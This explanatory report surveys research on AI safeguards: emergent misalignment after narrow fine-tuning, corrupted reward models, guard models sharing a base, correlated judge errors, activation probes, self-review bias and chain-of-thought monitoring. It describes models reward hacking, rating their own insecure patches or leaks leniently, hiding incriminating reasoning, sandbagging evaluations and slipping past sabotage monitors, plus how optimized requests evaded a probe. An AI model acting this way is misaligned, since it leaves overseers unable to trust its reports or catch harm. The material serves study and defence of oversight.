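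The fine-tuned models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could have missed the problem. Models trained on the same flawed code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training prompts asked for such code, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the misalignment depends on the intent that the training examples imply.

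The researchers also fine-tuned a base model, and it too became misaligned, at a higher rate than the version that had received all three stages. The later stages are therefore not needed for emergent misalignment, and they don't reliably prevent it. This is consistent with Dung and Mai's classification, which marks every method that builds on ordinary pretraining as vulnerable, except representation engineering. The comparison covered only one pair of models, and the researchers had to embed their questions in program code because the base model answered everything with code.

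Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured the spread in more detail in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets and tracked eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. They scored each change as a fraction of how much worse the behavior could have become, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

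The average rise across behaviors ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Deception was already common before the fine-tuning and rose in all eight models, though by only 0.005 in Qwen3.8-27B. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rose least, by at most 0.176. Refusal rates changed by six percentage points or less on average, which matches what Betley and colleagues saw. Fine-tuning on the benign versions of the same datasets had almost no effect.

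One training fault can thus weaken several behaviors, even if a developer trained them separately and regarded them as separate protections. It is hard to predict from a single test which behaviors will weaken. Of the pairs of fine-tuned models that scored identically on the eight questions most researchers use, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

It is unclear whether newer models are more or less susceptible. Betley and colleagues found the strongest effect, about 50%, in GPT-4.1, the most recent model they tested. Domingues and colleagues later found that the two newest models in their study changed least. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method could adjust only part of it, which may explain its small change. They ran each combination of model and dataset only once. The model that changed most also lost some general ability,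 so part of its score may reflect lower competence.

A fault in a reward model could spread further, because developers use its scores to train other models. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers in one field, with the harmful answer labeled as better. Before fine-tuning, the reward model never preferred the harmful answer in their tests. It did so in 86% of cases across seven other fields after training on medical pairs, and in 97% after training on financial pairs. A control trained to prefer the more polite of two sound medical answers chose the harmful answer in 9.5% of cases.

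On a standard benchmark, the two corrupted versions scored 78.5% and 79.0%, down from 83.8%. An uncorrupted reward model from the same family, built on a different base model, scored 77.9%. A developer choosing by overall score would have picked a corrupted version over that model, although the benchmark's safety category ranked the uncorrupted model higher. The same training data affected ordinary language models less. Puri and Prakash corrupted the reward model on purpose, and the preferences they measured don't show how much of the fault a language model would pick up from training on its scores.

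Reinforcement learning can also introduce faults without any harmful examples. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training runs in which models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, then became more misaligned on other tests. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that such exploits are acceptable, reduced this spread, much as asking for flawed code did in the earlier experiment. Training on invented documents meant to instill the same belief did not work, even though tests suggested that the model had absorbed it.

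Dung and Mai expected representation engineering to guard against emergent misalignment, and two experiments from 2026 partly support this. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers found a set of internal directions that one model already had before harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activations throughout the fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

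Intervening after fine-tuning worked less well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Steering its activations toward honesty reduced the rate only to 24.2% with one technique and 20.8% with another. The two experiments used different models and different internal directions, so timing may not be the only reason for the gap.

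## Guard models built from the same base model

A guard model is a separate network, so a fault introduced by fine-tuning the protected model doesn't spread to the guard. The two can still share weaknesses if they come from the same base model. Shared base models are common because companies that publish open models often build guards from them. Meta does so with Llama, Google with Gemma, Alibaba with Qwen and OpenAI with gpt-oss.

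### From base model to guard

ServiceNow, a business software company, describes the process in *AprielGuard* (2025). Its engineers started with a scaled-down version of the base model behind the company's own reasoning model, which has 15 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that a model learns in training). The guard has 8 billion. The engineers then took four steps:

1. They chose 16 categories of harm and listed the ways in which users try to manipulate a model.
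2. They used other language models to generate about 328,000 examples, with one label for harm and another for manipulation.
3. They put each example into a fixed template that holds the text to check, an instruction and the correct verdict.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the whole collection three times over, which made the correct verdicts more likely.

A finished guard still works by predicting text. It receives the content and the instruction and outputs a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". A developer can use the probability of that word as a score and compare it with a threshold.

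Fine-tuning teaches a guard model which content its developer considers unsafe. The model's vocabulary, languages and knowledge of chemistry or slang still come mostly from pretraining, which uses far more text.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 open guards on requests, on final answers and on chains of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers). They list the base of each guard:

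| Base family | Guards |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama Guard 1, 2, 3 (two sizes) and 4 from Meta; Nemotron Safety Guard from NVIDIA |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3Guard (three sizes), YuFeng-XGuard (two sizes) and Octopus from Alibaba; PolyGuard (two sizes) from Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute Ai2 |
| Gemma (Google) | ShieldGemma (two sizes) from Google |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | WildGuard from Ai2 |
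| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI |

Llama Guard 4 descends from Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, according to *AprielGuard*.

Fourteen of the 18 guards come from Llama or Qwen, so guards from two different companies may share a base model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's guard, for example, both come from Llama 3.1. If a business runs a Llama 3.1 chatbot behind both guards, all three layers come from the same base model.

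### What a guard inherits

Developers fix the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before pretraining, and fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged. A guard built from the same base model as the model it protects therefore usually has the same tokenizer. If a rare spelling breaks into meaningless fragments for the protected model, it breaks into the same fragments for a guard that shares its tokenizer. A guard with a different tokenizer gets different fragments and may recognize the word.

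A guard can also inherit poor coverage of a language or format, though fine-tuning can fill some of the gaps. PolyGuard, for example, was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages.

The test results show that such gaps are hard to predict from a guard's base model. Five of the six guards built from Llama models scored higher on the Chinese requests than on the English ones, although they might be expected to do worse in Chinese because Llama comes from an American company. The Chinese and English requests were separate samples, so the comparison is rough.

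Wu and colleagues also tested requests written in simple ciphers, and guards from every base had trouble with them. They scored the guards by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful items a guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. On chains of thought that followed the enciphered requests, gpt-oss-safeguard and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, which come from three different bases, all scored below 4. The two ShieldGemma models scored highest, at 55.5, but they probably marked everything unsafe, because their scores were identical on every cipher test and matched what a guard would get by doing so.

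As an example of missing knowledge, suppose a British user asks a chatbot, "What's the best way to clock my van before I sell it?" In British slang, clocking a vehicle means winding back its odometer, which is fraud if the seller hides it. The chatbot runs on a large model, and its guards are built from a much smaller model in the same family.

- The input guard has no grasp of the slang and treats the request as a question about the dashboard clock. It lets the request through.
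- The protected model recognizes the slang, so only its trained refusal now stands in the way. Suppose that fails and it writes an answer.
- The output guard gets a second chance. If the answer mentions the odometer, the guard can recognize the fraud without knowing the slang. If the answer sticks to the user's wording, the guard may miss it again.

A second input guard built from the same small model would probably miss the request too. A guard from another model family would help only if its pretraining covered the slang, and a larger guard from the same family might work just as well.

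If the protected model didn't know the slang either, it would explain how to set the dashboard clock, and no harm would follow. A knowledge gap is therefore often less dangerous when the guard and the protected model share it than when only the guard has it. The exception is harmful tasks that the model can do without understanding the content, such as reformatting or copying out a text that the user supplies.

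A guard model and the model it protects can fail together because they share habits of judgment from their base model. Suppose pretraining on academic writing has left both inclined to treat a formal tone as a sign of good intentions. A harmful request in formal language could then get past both the guard and the protected model's trained refusal, even though both models understand the request.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

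Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two guards each judge 90% of requests correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of requests and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For two equally accurate models giving yes-or-no verdicts, κ equals the correlation ρ between their failures. For multiple-choice questions, the full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

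The researchers used it to test nine models as judges of 39 others. The 39 models answered 8,707 difficult questions in their own words, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

Judge models gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for true accuracy. One large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version, with 41% against the Llama model's 51%. If the same applies to judgments of harm, a guard would be more likely to approve the errors of a protected model that resembles it.

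In a second analysis, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the researchers don't claim to know its cause.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the two models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

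A shared developer or architecture (network design) explains only part of this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy that shared neither chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, about three times the rate expected by chance. Having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture added 7.6. Models with the same architecture are also less closely related than models with the same base, because two companies can train the same design from scratch on different data.

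On the smaller leaderboard, two models also agreed 13.5 points more often when each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, while having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points.

Some relationships between models may not be public. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no announced link between the two. A developer can't always tell from product descriptions whether two guards come from the same base model, but comparing their errors may reveal it.

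These percentages don't translate directly to guards. A guard usually has only two verdicts, so when two guards are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. A stack's reliability depends on how often its guards are wrong on the same request.

### Judges from the same family and from different ones

Studies from 2026 measure this overlap in errors directly, though for general models acting as judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product data for online shops using 21 judge configurations, which varied the prompt as well as the model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with reference labels. The judges included small open models and six frontier models (the most capable of their time): three versions of Google's Gemini, plus GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

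| Judges | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Six frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.36 to 0.39 | 0.24 |

Each same-family pair in the last row is two Qwen judges that differ only in the random numbers used during fine-tuning. Even so, the two judges were far from making all the same errors.

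To interpret these correlations, both studies convert them into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. By the first row of the table, two judges from one family are worth about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families about 1.5. A change of family helps, but it falls well short of giving two independent opinions. Among the frontier models, it made no difference at all.

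For pairs of one frontier model and one small open model, the correlation was only 0.07, equivalent to about 1.9 independent votes. The small models were much less accurate, which limits how high the correlation can go, but the formula for two layers puts that limit at about 0.5, so the low correlation also reflects real differences in their errors. Hossain and colleagues also compared judges on pairs of answers from a safety dataset, which is closer to what guards do. On that dataset, three models from three companies had a correlation of 0.60, and the three Gemini models had one of 0.32.

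Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of AI agents, recommends judges with "meaningfully different training lineages" as one way to avoid shared errors. These results suggest that coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models have different lineages, at least among the most capable models.

Case difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of the overlap either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Difficulty, measured by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about an item, accounted for 7% to 34% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the number of difficulty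 levels.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attributed far more of the overlap between their safeguards on Vicuna to the difficulty of the items. But they measured difficulty by Vicuna's own failures, and an item can be easy for people but hard for nearly every language model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A stack of guards usually blocks a request if any guard flags it, rather than taking a majority vote, so the more relevant result is that all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions. That is still far more often than if their errors were independent. It also shows how much different models can add under an any-flag rule, although that rule causes more false refusals.

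### Reasons to share a base

The strongest argument for a shared base is that a guard needs the same knowledge as the model it protects. In the van example, a guard with that knowledge would have recognized the request. Building the guard from the same base, preferably at a similar size, is one way to provide it.

The guards that Wu and colleagues tested partly support this. PolyGuard's F1 on chains of thought rose from 65.9 at 0.5 billion parameters to 82.6 at 8 billion. YuFeng-XGuard's rose from 76.6 at 0.6 billion to 84.3 at 8 billion, though its score on requests barely changed. But a larger base model helps only if fine-tuning makes use of what the base has learned. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, did worse than the 8-billion version of Llama Guard 3 on requests, chains of thought and answers.

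Reusing a base model also saves money, because the company that trained it already has the weights, the right to use them and the software to run them. *AprielGuard* notes that several open guards have licenses that restrict commercial use. The guard also has to run alongside the protected model, and *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) puts the memory needed for a guard with 7 billion parameters at about 14 gigabytes. That favors a small relative of the protected model over a full-size copy, although the smaller model lacks some of the knowledge that justified a shared base. A probe on the protected model avoids most of the expense, but it depends on that model's own signals.

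Finally, one repair can reach every layer. If the base handles a certain script badly, fixing it fixes the problem for every model made from it afterwards. But existing guards don't improve until the developer remakes them from the new base, and a new defect in the base would spread in the same way.

Suppose trained refusal fails on 10% of harmful requests, and a developer can choose between two guards. One shares the protected model's base, misses 8% of harmful requests and has a failure correlation of 0.4 with the refusal. The other has a different base, misses 12% and has a correlation of 0.2. By the formula for two layers, the first pair lets through about 4.1% of harmful requests and the second about 3.1%. The less accurate guard is the better choice here, and would remain so until it missed nearly 18%. These correlations are invented, and a small enough gap between them would favor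 the shared base.

### Two guards from one base

Among the 18 guards are two from Alibaba that share a base, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3Guard's developers fine-tuned it on 1.19 million examples and YuFeng-XGuard's on 2.80 million. Here are their F1 scores, along with those of a smaller YuFeng-XGuard and the two guards from Llama 3.1:

| Guard | Base | Requests | Chains of thought | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
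| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3 | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion | Qwen3 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6 billion | Qwen3 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8 billion | Llama 3.1 | 86.0 | 77.7 | 80.8 |

The two larger Qwen guards, YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard, performed equally well on requests, but YuFeng-XGuard scored 8.5 points higher on chains of thought. Its smaller version, with less than a tenth of the parameters, also scored slightly higher on chains of thought than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The Llama 3.1 guards differed even more, by 13 to 15 points throughout. The base model alone therefore doesn't determine how well a guard performs.

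Wu and colleagues call the Qwen comparison suggestive, not causal, because data quality, labeling and fine-tuning details may also have differed. Their test labels came from a majority vote of three models, one of them a Qwen model. Since judges favor models similar to themselves, this may have helped the guards built from Qwen.

These scores also don't measure whether guards built from the same base model fail on the same requests, since two guards with equal scores can miss entirely different ones.

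The study also offers a rough test of whether guards do worse on text from models in their own family. Half the models that wrote the chains of thought and answers came from Qwen3 and half from Gemma 4. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard's scores on the two were within half a point of each other. The larger ShieldGemma, built from Gemma 2, did about 10 points worse on Gemma's text than on Qwen's. But Llama Guard 2, which is related to neither family, also did more than 8 points worse on Gemma's text, so ShieldGemma's difficulty probably has little to do with being built from a Gemma model.

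### Changing only the base

None of these studies compares guards built from the same base model as the system they protect with guards built from a different base model while keeping everything else the same. Wu and colleagues compared finished products that differ in several ways, and the judges in the other studies were mostly general models following instructions.

Mohammad and Bayazıt came closest to varying only the base model. They trained the same kind of probe on the same data for four models from different families, and its average F1 ranged from 84.7 on Qwen3-8B to 89.3 on OLMo2-7B. But they tested a probe rather than a guard, and they didn't report whether its errors coincided across models. The idea that a guard and the model it protects fail together because they share a base is therefore still a hypothesis, as is Alotaibi and Ahmed's idea that safeguards fail together because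 they protect the same model.

To test directly whether a shared base makes a guard miss the same harmful requests as the model it protects, a developer could fine-tune several guards of the same size on the same data, some from the protected model's base and some from another. The developer would set the guards' thresholds so that their false refusal rates are equal, then, for each guard, count the harmful requests that get past both it and the protected model's own refusals. At least two guards should differ only in random seed, as a control.

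The test would have to be large. For the small open judges, same-family and cross-family correlations differed by about 0.12 to 0.15. With 400 test items, Hossain and colleagues could only place the correlation among the Gemini judges between 0.32 and 0.51, a range wider than that difference. Good guards also miss few harmful requests, so the test would probably need thousands of such requests to collect enough misses.

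## Safeguards that depend on the protected model's own signals

A guard model works from text, so a developer can replace the protected model and leave the guard as it is. Other safeguards depend more closely on the protected model. A probe classifies the model's internal activations, self-review relies on the model's own judgment, and a chain-of-thought monitor checks the model's written reasoning. These signals can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and some take very little compute to use. But a change in the model can disable these safeguards even if the safeguards stay the same.

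### Probes on activations

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. Developers train the probe by finding weights that separate harmful examples from harmless ones, without changing the protected model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, developed to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main advantage is that they need little computation. By the paper's calculation, a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs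 about 8 billion.

A probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4 scores the whole exchange continuously while the model writes its answer. It was tested against two external classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from a model about a third of that size, on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. Each safeguard's threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. Attacks succeeded against the probe about 1.4% of the time, which was better than the smaller classifier and almost as good as the Haiku one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

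The researchers then ranked the exchanges by each safeguard's score. The rankings of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, and averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave better protection than any other combination they tried. All three safeguards were trained on the same exchanges, so the lower correlation plausibly comes from the probe's use of the protected model's own signals. The two external classifiers may also have been unusually similar, since both were fine-tuned from Anthropic models. The rank correlation covers all scores, not just the misses, so it isn't the ρ in the two-layer formula.

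In the production system, a probe scores every exchange and sends suspicious ones to an external classifier. The final score is a weighted average of their scores. The table compares this system with three earlier designs without probes. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

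| System | Red-team requests | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

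Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe, and none of them found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Anthropic measured the refusal rate by running the system in shadow mode on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. An earlier published version of its classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38%.

The clearest gain was an eightfold drop in cost from the previous design. The evidence that the probe made the system more secure is weaker. One vulnerability turned up in 198,000 requests, compared with about 1.7 expected at the previous design's rate, which is close to what we'd see if security hadn't changed. The two systems also guarded different Claude models.

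The order of the layers also matters. The probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier and made the final decision on the rest. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the external classifier never checks it, so the probe's error can cause both layers to fail even if the classifier would have judged the exchange differently.

### A probe that separated well and blocked nothing

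The middle-layer probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's Vicuna stack did much worse, even though it had an AUROC of 0.93 on a standard test. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. At its working threshold, the probe blocked 89 of the benchmark's 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the 300 requests that the search had optimized against it.

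Both results can be true because the search selected its requests partly to get past this probe, while the benchmark's requests were not written for that purpose. On average, the optimized requests scored 66.4 points lower than the originals. The highest score among them was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. A high AUROC on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe will do against someone who adapts to it.

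Anthropic's correlation result has the same limit, since it also comes from a fixed collection of attacks. The probe and the external classifier rank those attacks differently, but an attacker who searched for a request that got past both might still find one.

The production test did let people adapt their attacks, and the system held up well. There are several possible reasons:

- Anthropic's probe used every layer of the model, while the one on Vicuna used a single layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that performance dropped when they used fewer layers.
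- Anthropic's probe scored the answer as well as the request. An attacker can disguise a request, but the answer has to contain the harmful content in some form to be of use.
- It covered a narrow subject, while the benchmark's 100 behaviors were much more varied.
- The red-teamers faced the probe and the external classifier together, so their results don't show how the probe would have done alone.

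A probe may also learn something other than harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed's early-layer probe largely detected topic. Its AUROC was only 0.64 for distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, but 0.87 for distinguishing two harmless collections. Their middle-layer probe used a threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

### Replacing the model under a probe

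A probe's weights apply to the activations of one model. Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, used that model's activations. When a developer retrains a model, the same request may produce different activations, and the old weights may no longer detect harm. A text classifier would still work after the retraining, although the requests it most needs to catch might differ.

When Alotaibi and Ahmed moved from Vicuna to Llama-2, the three safeguards that examine only the text of a request had exactly the same block rates on both models. The probes' rates changed, even though the researchers had retrained them for Llama-2. The early-layer probe, for example, blocked 21 of the original harmful requests on Vicuna and 44 on Llama-2.

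The middle-layer probe seemed to improve the most. On Vicuna it blocked 30 of the 800 requests collected from all the searches, and on Llama-2 it blocked 514. But it hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because Llama-2 was already resisting nearly all the requests the probe blocked. In the search aimed at this probe, it blocked the final request for 48 of the 100 behaviors, but the attack on the bare model had succeeded on only one of those.

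We would see this if the probe and the model's trained refusal relied on the same internal representation of harm. In that case, fine-tuning that damaged the representation could disable both. Alotaibi and Ahmed offer a simpler explanation, that the search had failed on those behaviors and left behind requests that were easy to stop. Their data fit either explanation.

### A model that reviews its own actions

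Self-review depends even more on the protected model, because the model's own judgment is the safeguard. A coding agent might write a patch (a set of changes to a program) and then answer whether the patch is safe to merge. The developer doesn't need a second model, and the extra question takes little compute because the model reuses the computation already done for the conversation.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge their own actions more leniently. They asked a model to rate the same action in three formats:

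- In a new context, the action appears in a message from the user, with nothing to suggest that the model produced it.
- In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within a single response.

The paper reports testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although it names eleven. All of them rated their own actions more favorably in at least some tasks. In one task, the researchers planted instructions in program files that led the models to write insecure code. Models were up to five times as likely to approve the resulting patches when the patches appeared as the models' own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context and 0 when the leak appeared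 as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model "you wrote this" typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. The bias came instead from the structure of the conversation. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce it.

The researchers also measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, using patches they could check by running the software's tests. The AUROC was 0.99 in a new context, but fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, mostly because the ratings of incorrect patches went up.

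This fall in AUROC can make the monitor miss many more bad patches. Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches form two bell curves of equal width, and a developer sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of the good patches. The monitor then misses about 5% of the bad patches at an AUROC of 0.99, and about 46% at 0.89.

Developers could easily overlook this, because they usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When the model rated another model's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the two formats that had caused trouble. A developer would therefore choose a threshold suited to a much more accurate monitor than the one deployed. These AUROC figures come from one example with coding tasks, and the other tasks had no comparable way to establish the right answer. The bias also appeared on fixed examples in some computer-use tasks, so such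 tests don't always miss it.

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and its transcript into a new context before asking for a rating. This takes more computing but avoids the bias. It doesn't make the reviewer independent, because the same model still writes the action and judges it. If the model lacks the knowledge to identify a function as insecure, a new context won't supply it. A training fault like the ones that Betley and colleagues introduced could change both how the agent acts and how it judges actions. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and self-review is the extreme case.

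Dung and Mai list collusion as a way for AI systems to defeat oversight by other AI systems. Models that excuse their own actions can also defeat oversight, without any intent to cooperate, so evidence that a model isn't scheming doesn't show that it can review itself. Khullar and colleagues tested only simple prompts and short tasks, and the bias might be stronger or weaker in sessions with many steps.

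### Reading the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning text, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions, which developers can then block or review more closely. The reasoning text is useful because training doesn't normally reward it for looking good, so it may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

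In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, look for reward hacking during a training run for what was then the company's most advanced model. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. GPT-4o caught it much more often when it could read the other model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and outputs.

All such monitors rely on the model writing down what it is doing, and a single training decision can make the model stop. Suppose a reinforcement learning grader sees the chain of thought and gives a low score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The model can then raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If it learns to do the second, it will keep cheating and the monitors will lose the evidence of it.

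Adding monitors doesn't help much with this, because the same change affects all of them. If 30% of the cheating left no trace in the reasoning, monitors that read only the reasoning would miss at least that 30%, no matter how many there were or which companies built them. Only a monitor that also checked the model's actions could catch more.

Developers therefore try to hide the chain of thought from graders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model describes keeping the chain of thought useful to monitors as a core goal of the company's research. OpenAI has also built software that scans training runs for graders that can see the chain of thought.

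### Chains of thought exposed by mistake

The software found that OpenAI had trained several recent models partly with graders that could see the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored 1.5% of training attempts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's account of the incident in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

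Anthropic has made the mistake of exposing its models' chain of thought during training more than once, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, potentially weakening the monitoring of all three models. A separate error had already exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training. Anthropic also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it hadn't decided whether to avoid doing so.

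Redwood suggests that checking 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the error that affected 8% of samples. The chance of finding at least one affected sample would have been over 99.9%, compared with under 1% for the error that affected less than 0.01%.

OpenAI concluded that its mistake had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the grader's scores, and a general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and got the same monitorability score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

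Redwood mostly agreed, and estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the concern raised by the incident. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these tests to detect. If the model's reasoning revealed a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only in those, it would penalize about 1.5 attempts in 100,000 (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might then learn to stop mentioning the goal while its overall monitorability stayed the same. Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of one may involve more training than most experiments on the question. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed evidence of this kind.

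Even then, monitors might catch harmful actions. A model can easily leave out a passing remark about its goals, but it may not be able to carry out a complicated task without writing down the steps. Redwood therefore thinks the exposure did more damage to researchers' ability to discover a model's goals than to their ability to stop it from acting on them.

Keeping the chain of thought away from graders doesn't remove all the training pressure on it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes how answers look can also change the reasoning. Developers also train new models partly on text from older ones, which could pass on a tendency to leave things out of the reasoning. Redwood considers both effects potentially more important than OpenAI's accidental exposure of chains of thought to graders. Its researchers also guess that Claude models put less of their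 reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, mainly because training on answers has carried over to the reasoning.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in an agent's behavior, such as deception. In December 2025 it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Nine months later, it released Astra and warned that monitorability had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the term "substantial decrease" from Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release.

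According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught and sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is consistent with Redwood's view that hard tasks force a model to write more down.

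The warning is mostly about what Astra can do when told to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. But if those flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, Astra may have received fewer of them partly because it is harder to monitor.

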